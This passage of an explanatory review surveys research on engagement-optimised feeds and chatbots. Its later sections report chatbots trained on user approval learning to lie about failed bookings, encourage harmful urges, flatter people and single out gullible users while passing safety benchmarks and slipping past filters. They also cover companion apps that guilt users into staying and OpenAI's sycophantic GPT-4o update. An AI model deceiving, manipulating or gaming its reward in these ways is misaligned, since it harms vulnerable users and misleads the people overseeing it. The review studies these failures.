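| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
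| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on significantly affected every outcome in the table except partisanship and affective polarisation, while switching it off had no significant effect on any of them. For example, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm called the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

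Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow help explain the difference. A browser extension recorded what some participants would see on each feed. Posts from conservatives were about 20% more common on the algorithmic feed and posts from political activists 27% more common, while posts from news organisations were 58% less common. People who switched the algorithm on started following more conservative activists. The share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was then also 9 percentage points higher, so turning the algorithm off again would not have restored their old feed. Most users in the Meta experiment had probably followed accounts the algorithm suggested, and they kept following them after it was turned off.

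This is the clearest evidence from these experiments that a deployed feed changed what people believe, but it has some weaknesses. Only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it, so they may respond differently from other people. The result held when the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control. Nobody switched the algorithm on and then off again, so we don't know how long the new opinions lasted. The effects also seem to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views hardly changing.

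The experiment also does not show user tampering. X's ranking changed opinions and increased engagement, but the change in opinions may have been a side effect that did nothing to raise engagement.

Researchers can also alter particular parts of a feed. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) describes a browser extension that intercepts and reorders posts before the user sees them, again without the platform's help. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used an extension on X to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down. Gauthier and colleagues report that this influenced affective polarisation, whereas switching the whole algorithm on or off in their own experiment did not. The results are compatible because Piccardi and colleagues targeted the posts most likely to affect feelings about the other party, while X's algorithm changes many things at once.

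### A sleep reminder that kept people up

A temporary change can also have lasting effects through what the recommender learns about the user. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found an example on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In the spring of 2022, twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For one week, the platform raised the ranking score of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The boost ended for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed.

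Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the treated group used the app 14.75% *more* late at night and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks later their late-night use was still 3.6% higher. Their overall use stayed up to 1% higher for six weeks before the difference faded.

The researchers' explanation is that the platform had been showing some people too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. A recommender that rarely shows someone a kind of video collects little data on whether they like it. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the recommender used it to adjust the feed after the boost ended.

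Luo and colleagues could not observe the recommender learning, so they looked for signs of it in what it served. Games, anime and sports, which they describe as related to celebrity entertainment, took up more of the feed during the campaign and in the eight weeks afterwards. Books, cars and rural life took up less. They then separated what the system served from how people responded:

videos watched = videos recommended × share of those videos watched

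The share of recommended videos that people watched rose in almost every category, with no clear relation to how closely the category was linked to celebrities. If the reminders had worked like advertisements for celebrities, the rise should have been largest for celebrity videos and similar material. The number of videos recommended in each category, however, did depend on how closely the category was linked to celebrities. Together, these results suggest that the recommender had changed which categories it served and had also become better at choosing videos within each one.

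The reminders may instead have made people fonder of the app in general. Luo and colleagues can't rule this out, but viewing of live streams, which the video recommender did not control, stayed the same.

The effect is large enough to call for some caution. Only 18.5% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the reminders explain the whole difference in late-night use, each additional person who received one must have used the app about 93% more late at night that week, which is a lot for a single video of under 30 seconds. The theory also predicts the largest response among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit this pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

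### How a better guess can look like a new taste

Viewing records from such an experiment can easily suggest that people's tastes have changed even when they haven't. Suppose a user always watches 60% of the gaming videos that appear in their feed and 30% of everything else. If the recommender learns this and shows more gaming videos, gaming will make up a larger share of what the user watches, though their tastes are the same as before.

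| Per 100 recommended videos | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming videos recommended | 10 | 30 |
| Gaming videos watched | 6 | 18 |
| Other videos watched | 27 | 21 |
| Gaming share of all videos watched | 18% | 46% |
| Share of recommended gaming videos watched | 60% | 60% |

Total viewing rises by 18% and gaming's share of it more than doubles, although the user hasn't changed. The last row shows this, but only a platform that also records what it recommended can calculate that row. The share in that row can also be misleading, because it would rise if the recommender got better at picking gaming videos, even if the user's taste stayed the same.

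A post-period like Google's, in which both groups saw the same videos after the campaign, would better test whether the people had changed or only the recommender had.

The right remedy depends on whether a feed has changed the user or only the recommender's record of the user. Clearing that record would remove an effect that exists only there, but if the user's tastes had changed, their behaviour would soon lead the system to recommend the same content again. The distinction may matter less to someone who is still scrolling at 3 a.m. and wishes they weren't.

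### What people would have watched anyway

Many researchers think that users' own demand explains most of what they watch. The best direct evidence comes from Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They chose 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans, covering October 2021 to December 2022. Most of the chosen histories came from people who watched far-right news channels.

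For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos that the real person had watched, so that YouTube had the same information about each account. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos. The others followed YouTube's recommendations in different ways, by taking the top video in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar or a random one from the homepage. The researchers defined the person's own contribution as

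preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the recommender led to

On average, people watched more partisan videos than they would have if they had let YouTube choose, and this held for all three ways of following recommendations. The gap was small for viewers of centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. The accounts that followed recommendations did not drift towards more extreme videos.

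In another test, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations nearly disappeared from YouTube's sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lasted longer on the homepage.

These are good reasons to doubt that YouTube in 2022 was pushing typical users towards extremism. But an automated account can't be persuaded of anything, so the study measures only what the recommender shows. The 60 videos used as a baseline also came from a person who may have followed YouTube's recommendations for years. If those recommendations had made the person more partisan, the formula would count that change as the person's own preference. YouTube had also changed its algorithm substantially in 2019, so the results may not apply to the earlier version.

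Other evidence supports the sceptics. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite studies that followed real users for months and found that their viewing of radical videos did not increase over time and closely matched what they read elsewhere. In the Facebook experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, people who saw fewer posts from their own side became more likely to engage with each one they still saw, as we would expect if they wanted those posts.

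Demand doesn't explain everything, however. In the experiment on X, randomly changing people's feeds affected whom they chose to follow. And "demand" here means whatever people watch, including content they would rather not be shown.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot

Demand also limits covert persuasion by chatbots, because the user usually chooses the subject. Most earlier experiments avoided this problem by paying people to discuss a political question with a chatbot meant to change their minds. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people choose the topic themselves.

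The researchers built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After a four-week period for participants to get used to the service, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for the main experiment. The first group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. The second used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

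| | Covert, eight weeks | Open, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for the change in support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert effect is barely statistically significant on the full attitude scale and not significant on the question about the monthly payment. Velez and colleagues added the calculation in percentage points after seeing the data.

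One reason for the difference is that covert persuasion rarely happened. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economic news story to the app for everyone, but 40% of the covert group still never encountered basic income.

The rarity of covert arguments only partly explains the small effect. Among people who did receive one, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest openings, but were no more persuaded. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

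The comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of open persuasion, because the researchers measured its effect immediately after the conversation, before it could fade. In a side experiment, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. Attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. If the effect of the open argument about basic income faded at the same rate, it would still be about six times as large as that of the covert one.

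The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less inclined to keep using it, although they had not used it any less during the eight weeks. A company that optimised for retention might therefore have a reason to avoid this kind of persuasion. But the researchers wrote the instructions and deliberately kept them restrained. The experiment tests what a company could achieve by secretly changing a chatbot's instructions, rather than what a chatbot might learn to do if training rewarded it for keeping people talking. Such a chatbot could also influence people on whatever subjects they already liked to discuss, not just one policy question.

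### What short experiments miss

Most of these experiments compare individuals over a few weeks or months, so they could miss changes that are slow, rare or spread across a whole society.

The Facebook experiments were too short to detect a change as slow as the rise in affective polarisation in the United States. Polarisation rose by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or 0.026 a year, and people in the experiments answered the main survey questions after about six weeks on average. Even if Facebook had caused the entire national trend and a chronological feed had stopped it at once, the two groups would have differed by only 0.003 standard deviations, a tenth of the smallest difference the experiment could detect. After a full year, the difference would still have been slightly too small to detect.

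A small average effect can also include a large effect on a few people. If a feed moves one user in a hundred by a full standard deviation and does not affect anyone else, the average changes by only 0.01 standard deviations. The people most at risk may be missing from the sample. Hosseinmardi and colleagues used automated accounts partly because heavy viewers of extreme videos are rare and unlikely to volunteer for studies.

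Effects on a whole society are even harder to measure, because they reach both the treatment and control groups. Milli and colleagues point out that the Facebook experiment, like an ordinary A/B test, could not capture how ranking changes what people write. Users with a chronological feed also saw posts from friends whose feeds were still ranked. In the sleep-reminder experiment, the recommender learned from all users, so the control group's feed may have changed too. Luo and colleagues therefore regard their estimates as lower bounds.

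These arguments show that the experiments are compatible with large effects, but not that such effects exist. National trends give some reason to doubt large effects, at least on polarisation. Polarisation had been rising in the United States for decades before social media, and between 1996 and 2012 it rose fastest among the groups least likely to use the internet. Other countries with similar platforms don't show a consistent increase. Social media could still have contributed in more recent years, or changed people in ways that have little to do with political parties.

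### What a decisive study would measure

A better study would start with people who had not yet used the feed, since the experiment on X suggests that early exposure may matter most. It would give different rankings to whole towns or groups of friends, so that creators and conversations could change too. It would run for years, and the platform would publicly register each change to its algorithm. Bagchi and colleagues note that platforms do not have to disclose even major changes, although researchers now register their plans in advance.

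The platform would record everything it recommended and everything people watched. At the end, both groups would get the same feed for several weeks, with the same followed accounts and a recommender that retained nothing from before. The researchers would then measure what people chose in that feed, what they read and watched on other services, and what they believed. They would report the average change and how many people had changed a great deal. They would also ask people whether they welcomed the change.

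To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations, the study would need about 17,000 people in each group. Detecting a difference of 0.003 would take about 1.7 million per group. Assigning whole towns instead of individuals would require even more people. Academics can't recruit on that scale, but the Chinese platform, which has over 400 million users a day, assigned a tenth of its users to sleep reminders.

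Ethics may be a greater obstacle than numbers. Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce people's exposure to like-minded posts rather than increase it, partly because an increase might have polarised them. Giving some towns a feed that researchers expected to be harmful would be hard to justify. But companies launch new rankings in some places before others, and they could choose those places at random and let outside researchers measure the effects.

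## Chatbots rewarded for long conversations and approval, 2023 to 2025

A feed can only show posts and videos that someone has already made. Some earlier chatbots had a similar limit. Zo, which Microsoft ran from 2016 to 2019, relied on an index of more than 80 million statements and responses taken from public forums. It searched the index for statements similar to what a user typed and returned one of the responses. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024) describes how editors shaped Zo's personality by removing statement-response pairs from the index.

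A chatbot built on a large language model writes each reply itself, so nobody can review its replies in advance. A reply can also depend on everything the user has said, including that they are lonely or easily persuaded. The company optimises the chatbot directly, whereas publishers on Facebook took months to learn what the ranking rewarded and change what they wrote.

### Chai's reward for keeping people talking

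Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made these chatbots more engaging. The company started with a 6-billion-parameter language model and fine-tuned it on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. It then trained a much smaller reward model on logs of users' conversations.

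The logs supplied the labels, so Chai didn't have to pay anyone to rate replies. One label recorded whether the user went on talking, for instance by sending at least two more messages. Another recorded whether the user pressed a button to get a different reply. The reward model that worked best combined the two:

reward = P(user goes on talking and does not ask for another reply)

Each time a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted reward. This method, called best-of-N, changes which replies people see without changing the chatbot. Suppose 2% of the drafts are clingy and the reward model always prefers those. Users would then get a clingy reply 7.8% of the time with four drafts (1 − 0.98⁴) and 27.6% of the time with sixteen. When Chai tried sixteen drafts instead of four, conversations became 13.6% longer, but Chai stayed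 with four because of the extra cost and delay.

Chai compared three reward models with the plain chatbot over 30 days, giving each to a separate group of new users. Retention here is the share of users active on day 30, and all changes are relative to the plain chatbot.

| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Requests for another reply | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
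| Go on talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

If 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% gain raises that to about 13%. These effects are much larger than the fractions of a percent that Kuaishou and YouTube reported, though Chai started from a weak chatbot with no reward model.

Rewarding continuation alone (first row) produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention, which suggests that the qualities that prolong a conversation are not quite the same as those that bring users back. If return visits are better evidence of welfare than long conversations, as Kleinberg and colleagues' model implies, the second reward model (second row) probably served users better than the first, though some users may have returned out of habit or loneliness.

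Irvine and colleagues did not measure effects on well-being or report whether the replies that won were kinder, funnier or more manipulative than the ones that lost. They also left out the heaviest use when measuring conversation length, counting only conversations of up to 100 messages because a few very long ones made the average unstable. On one day in October 2022, half of all conversations on the app had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500.

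Chai continued to treat engagement as the measure of quality. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a chatbot that picks one of three small models at random to write each reply, and found that it retained users better than OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. They concede that retention may not match what really matters, but propose time spent in the app as the additional measure.

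### Meta's experience with user signals

Meta used a more cautious version of this approach for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta released eight new versions of the underlying model between July 2024 and April 2025 and gave each a week-long A/B test. Seven increased engagement, and the best raised use per active user by 19.4%. The main reward came from a model that predicted which replies trained annotators would find more engaging.

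Meta also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. It decided that these predictions were too easy to exploit for use in reinforcement learning, so it used them only to help select examples for fine-tuning. For example, people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them and wishing them good night, so a model trained on thumbs-up learns to favour flattery. OpenAI had a similar problem with an update to ChatGPT in April 2025.

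Meta's annotator-based reward could also fail. One reward model scored the twelfth version's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range, but use per active user fell by 2.9%. Meta concluded that it had optimised the reward too hard, and afterwards tried to keep such rates below 65%. This is an example of Goodhart's law in a deployed chatbot, and Meta caught it because engagement fell. The same check would have missed a flaw in the reward that made the chatbot worse for people but raised engagement.

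### Training on the approval of simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a chatbot would learn if its developer trained it directly on users' approval. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, using other language models to play the users and rate each reply from 1 to 10.

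The training repeated four steps:

1. The current chatbot talks to many simulated users.
2. The simulated users rate its replies.
3. The program takes the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, which stand in for thumbs-up and thumbs-down.
4. Training makes the chatbot more likely to write replies like the good examples and less likely to write replies like the bad ones.

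The researchers built four kinds of conversation in which they expected approval to be a poor guide:

| Conversation | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful urge, such as drinking or theft | Encourage it |
| Booking | Can't see that the booking tool has failed | Say the booking worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user to try it |
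| Politics | Reveals an opinion while asking a question | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme in later rounds. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wanted reassurance about taking medicine from work to sell. The trained chatbot said that taking the medicine was "more like a temporary loan". Gemma-2, another model family, also became much more harmful in sizes up to 27 billion parameters.

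Because Williams and colleagues compared the same model before and after training, we can attribute the change to the training. The change didn't require a long horizon, since the conversations lasted only one or two turns. In most of these cases, the chatbot exploited what users already wanted or couldn't see, which is the failure of misreading the user. The advice conversations came closer to changing the user, because the chatbot persuaded a simulated user to try something risky, the user enjoyed it, and their later ratings went up.

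### Singling out the vulnerable

Most people in therapy would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to drink. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, and the others rewarded good advice. The researchers gave the chatbot a short profile of each user, which suggested that gameable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

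Even when only 2% of users could be manipulated into giving positive feedback, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while still giving the others appropriate advice.

A small calculation shows why training finds this strategy. The ratings are invented.

| | Gameable users (2%) | Other users (98%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating for good advice | 4 | 8 |
| Rating for harmful encouragement | 9 | 2 |

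Giving everyone good advice scores an average of 7.92 and encouraging everyone scores 2.14, so a chatbot that couldn't tell users apart would score highest by giving good advice. One that can tell them apart scores 8.02 by giving good advice to the 98% and encouragement to the 2%. If its developer ran an A/B test, they would see average satisfaction rise by 0.1, and a random sample of 100 conversations would contain about two harmful ones.

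Standard safety tests didn't reveal the problem. Williams and colleagues ran the trained chatbot on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, and the version trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original model. The benchmark questions don't come from people with the profiles that trigger the behaviour. To find the behaviour, a company would have to separately test how the chatbot treats its most vulnerable users, which requires some idea of who they are.

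The chatbot could target gameable users even when their profiles didn't describe them as gullible. In one follow-up with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to target people who liked red. In another, the profiles and opening messages were identical, so the chatbot could tell users apart only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. A real chatbot that misjudged users this often could harm many people who would never have rewarded it.

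### Fixes that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy. The first was to mix in ordinary safety examples, which made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, but it improved the benchmark scores, so the chatbot looked safer than it was.

The second used another language model to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but no version worked everywhere. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to raise doubts about the trip, for example with discouraging remarks about the weather in New York, which the filter was less likely to catch. The filter had in effect become part of the reward, and the chatbot could exploit its gaps too. Filtering still seems worth doing,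 since outright lies are probably worse than discouraging remarks, but a developer can't assume that whatever gets past the filter is harmless.

The simulation limits what we can conclude about real chatbots. The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, and made some of them unrealistic by having the booking tool always fail and risky choices reliably turn out to be enjoyable. A language model told to play a gullible patient may also be easier to please than any actual patient. The researchers tested the 2% result only in therapy conversations. They said they aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does, and repeating the experiment on vulnerable people would be hard to justify. The targeting of gameable users is probably the result that applies best to real chatbots, because it depends more on whether the chatbot can recognise these users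 than on how many there are.

In 2023 the press reported that a man had died by suicide after talking with a chatbot on Chai's app. Williams and colleagues suggest that training for engagement could have produced the chatbot's messages, but this is conjecture. Chai's published method selects among drafts and doesn't train the chatbot on them, and a model fine-tuned on novels could write melodramatic messages without any reward for engagement.

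### When the user says goodbye

There is direct evidence that companion apps on the market use emotional pressure when users say goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked how often people say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app. Across three sets of conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share could exceed half in very long conversations.

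They then audited six popular apps, running 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, a script sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of the researchers classified the app's reply.

| App | Manipulative responses to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

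The average for the first five is 37.4%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included guilt, hints about something the user would miss by leaving, and role-played physical restraint. Because the users were scripted and the chats were short, these figures describe how the apps respond to a fairly new user, and might be different for someone who has used the same companion for a year.

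De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on people by having 1,161 American adults talk to the researchers' own chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a neutral goodbye or a message taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Response to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
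| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Says there is one more thing to tell the user | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role play | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The "one more thing" message kept people in the conversation by making them curious, and several of the other messages made them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative message, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite about it. A second experiment found that the "one more thing" message worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

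This is a serious problem for a reward like Chai's. If a user answers a clingy message with "I'm leaving now" and then has to say it again, the reward counts the clingy message as a success because two more messages followed it.

Tracking retention might correct some of this. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale of 100. The neutral goodbye scored 46, the plea not to leave 70 and the grabbed arm 74. But "one more thing", which had kept people longest, scored only 43. A company that tracked retention would therefore have reason to drop the crudest tactics and keep the most effective one. But these were stated intentions about an imaginary app, and none of the experiments checked whether people came back the next day.

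### Training, prompts or characters?

De Freitas and colleagues leave open why the apps respond this way. The models may have been trained to increase engagement. A developer could also have told the chatbot to be affectionate and reluctant to part in its prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. On Character.ai and similar apps, users create many of the characters themselves, and those who create a possessive boyfriend presumably want him to behave this way. The model may also have learned the behaviour from fiction in which lovers protest when one of them leaves.

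Comparing the apps doesn't settle why some used manipulative farewells. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had no manipulative farewells and did not sell premium add-ons, which fits the idea that commercial incentives matter. But its purpose also differs from that of the other apps, and presumably its prompts do too. Chai, the only company in the audit known to have published a reward for longer conversations, had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the other five. This is evidence against engagement training explaining the whole pattern, although Chai may have changed its methods since 2023.

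More transcripts alone would not show why a chatbot behaves as it does. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed about 47,000 turns of conversation with Replika, Character.ai and a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the observed behaviour. When users were distressed, Replika tended to ask questions and offer warmth, while GPT-4.1 tended to give advice. But as Chu and colleagues point out, the method can't recover the objective a company trained on. A chatbot whose prompt told it to ask questions would look the same as one that had learned to ask them because questions keep people talking.

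An experiment could separate the effect of training on user feedback from the effect of the character's prompt. A company could run the same character, with the same prompt, on its model before and after this training, and compare the responses to a few hundred farewells. It could then keep the model fixed and change the prompt. Williams and colleagues compared models before and after such training in simulation, but Chai's and Meta's published tests don't include that comparison for farewells.

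A company can select a chatbot's prompt for engagement without training the model on engagement. Suppose an employee writes two versions of a character, one that says goodbye when the user wants to leave and one that always has one more thing to say. If the company runs an A/B test and keeps the second version because its conversations are longer, it has selected a manipulative farewell.

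## ChatGPT's sycophantic update of April 2025 and what followed

In April 2025 OpenAI chose between versions of ChatGPT in much the same way. It updated GPT-4o, the default model, after favourable A/B tests. Three days after completing the launch, it began to withdraw the update because the chatbot had become noticeably sycophantic.

Most of what outsiders know comes from two accounts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem published a week after the launch, explains how the company trained and reviewed the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which describes how OpenAI chose the version it launched. The company was explaining its own mistake, and some of the employees spoke anonymously, so it matters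 which account each fact comes from.

According to OpenAI, the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a milder example. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

### A reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down

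OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good replies. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The result depends on how much each signal counts, as with the points in Facebook's feed.

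The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and introduced fresher data. OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but it believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not explain what the primary signal measures or how much influence it lost.

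Changes that pass separate tests can fail in combination. Suppose, for illustration, that the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.20 higher than a flattering one. Adding the thumbs signal shifts the scores by 0.15 towards the flattering reply, and another change shifts them by 0.10 in the same direction. With either change alone, the candid reply still leads, by 0.05 or 0.10 respectively, but with both, the flattering reply leads by 0.05.

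The thumbs data had some value, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also tend to approve of agreeable answers, a weakness that Williams and colleagues had exploited in their simulation five months earlier.

OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o on users' approval before April. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report quoted by ziyunli, describes a method that staff called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed people two responses and recorded which one they preferred. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on these signals hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but users liked the model. Engineers therefore kept relying on the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

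### Choosing the version that people came back to

OpenAI once paid little attention to how often people used its products. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track use by the hour, day, week and month. Some of his colleagues objected, because until then they had cared about whether their research demonstrations impressed people. By April 2025 the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure.

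For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and shortlisted those that scored best for intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested the shortlist, and a version known internally as HH won. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI confirms that the A/B tests looked good, but its post-mortem doesn't mention whether users returned daily. OpenAI says only that such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns".

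User metrics therefore influenced the update at two points. During training, user approval was part of the reward, so it affected which replies the model learned to write. After training, OpenAI chose among finished models partly by how many users returned each day, the kind of outer loop Krueger and colleagues had studied in simulation. Neither account says that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to maximise return visits.

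Even if OpenAI had removed user ratings from training, choosing by daily return could still have favoured whichever candidate flattered people most.

The A/B test was also a poor check on the new reward, because both used thumbs-up ratings. If training raises ratings by making the model more flattering, the flattery will look like an improvement in a test that uses the same ratings.

OpenAI's last check was what it calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. OpenAI says some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that they were more worried about its tone and style, and that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had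 set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if staff discussed the problem among themselves but never recorded it as an objection to the launch.

OpenAI launched the update because the people who had tried it liked it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". Its launch process had no test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

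Once everyone had HH, OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. This doesn't necessarily contradict the A/B tests. Users in a small test may enjoy a compliment without seeing how many other people get the same one. After the launch, they could compare replies and notice that ChatGPT was telling many of them they were geniuses. Alternatively, most users may have continued to like HH, and OpenAI may have heard mainly from those who didn't.

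### The version that OpenAI restored

OpenAI finished launching HH on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it, and late that night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI replaced the very sycophantic version with an earlier one that it described as having "more balanced responses". Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify the earlier version as GG, released in late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI still restored GG because it was better than its predecessors at maths, science and coding, and the company did not want to lose those gains.

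The earlier training on users' preferences may explain why GG, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored, was also sycophantic. The rollback removed whatever the April update had added, but not what GPT-4o had already learned from millions of preference comparisons.

Other signs of the problem appeared before April. In March, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe to them.

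Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalised and three died. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and killed himself in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

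Raine was already talking to ChatGPT about suicide before the April update, so the update can't explain every case. A collection of cases also can't show how many crises ChatGPT caused, because hundreds of millions of people used it and some would have become ill anyway. The conversations are better evidence of how the chatbot behaved once someone was in trouble.

### Experiments on sycophantic advice

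In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how flattery affects people who ask chatbots for advice, most of whom are not in a crisis. They first gave 11 leading models, including GPT-4o, more than 11,000 requests and statements about people's own behaviour. On average, the models affirmed what the user had done or wanted to do 49% more often than humans did.

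The collection included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other members had decided that each of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. That figure alone doesn't prove flattery, because a model that judged disputes at random would also side with about half of the posters. The models' excess approval on ordinary requests for advice is better evidence.

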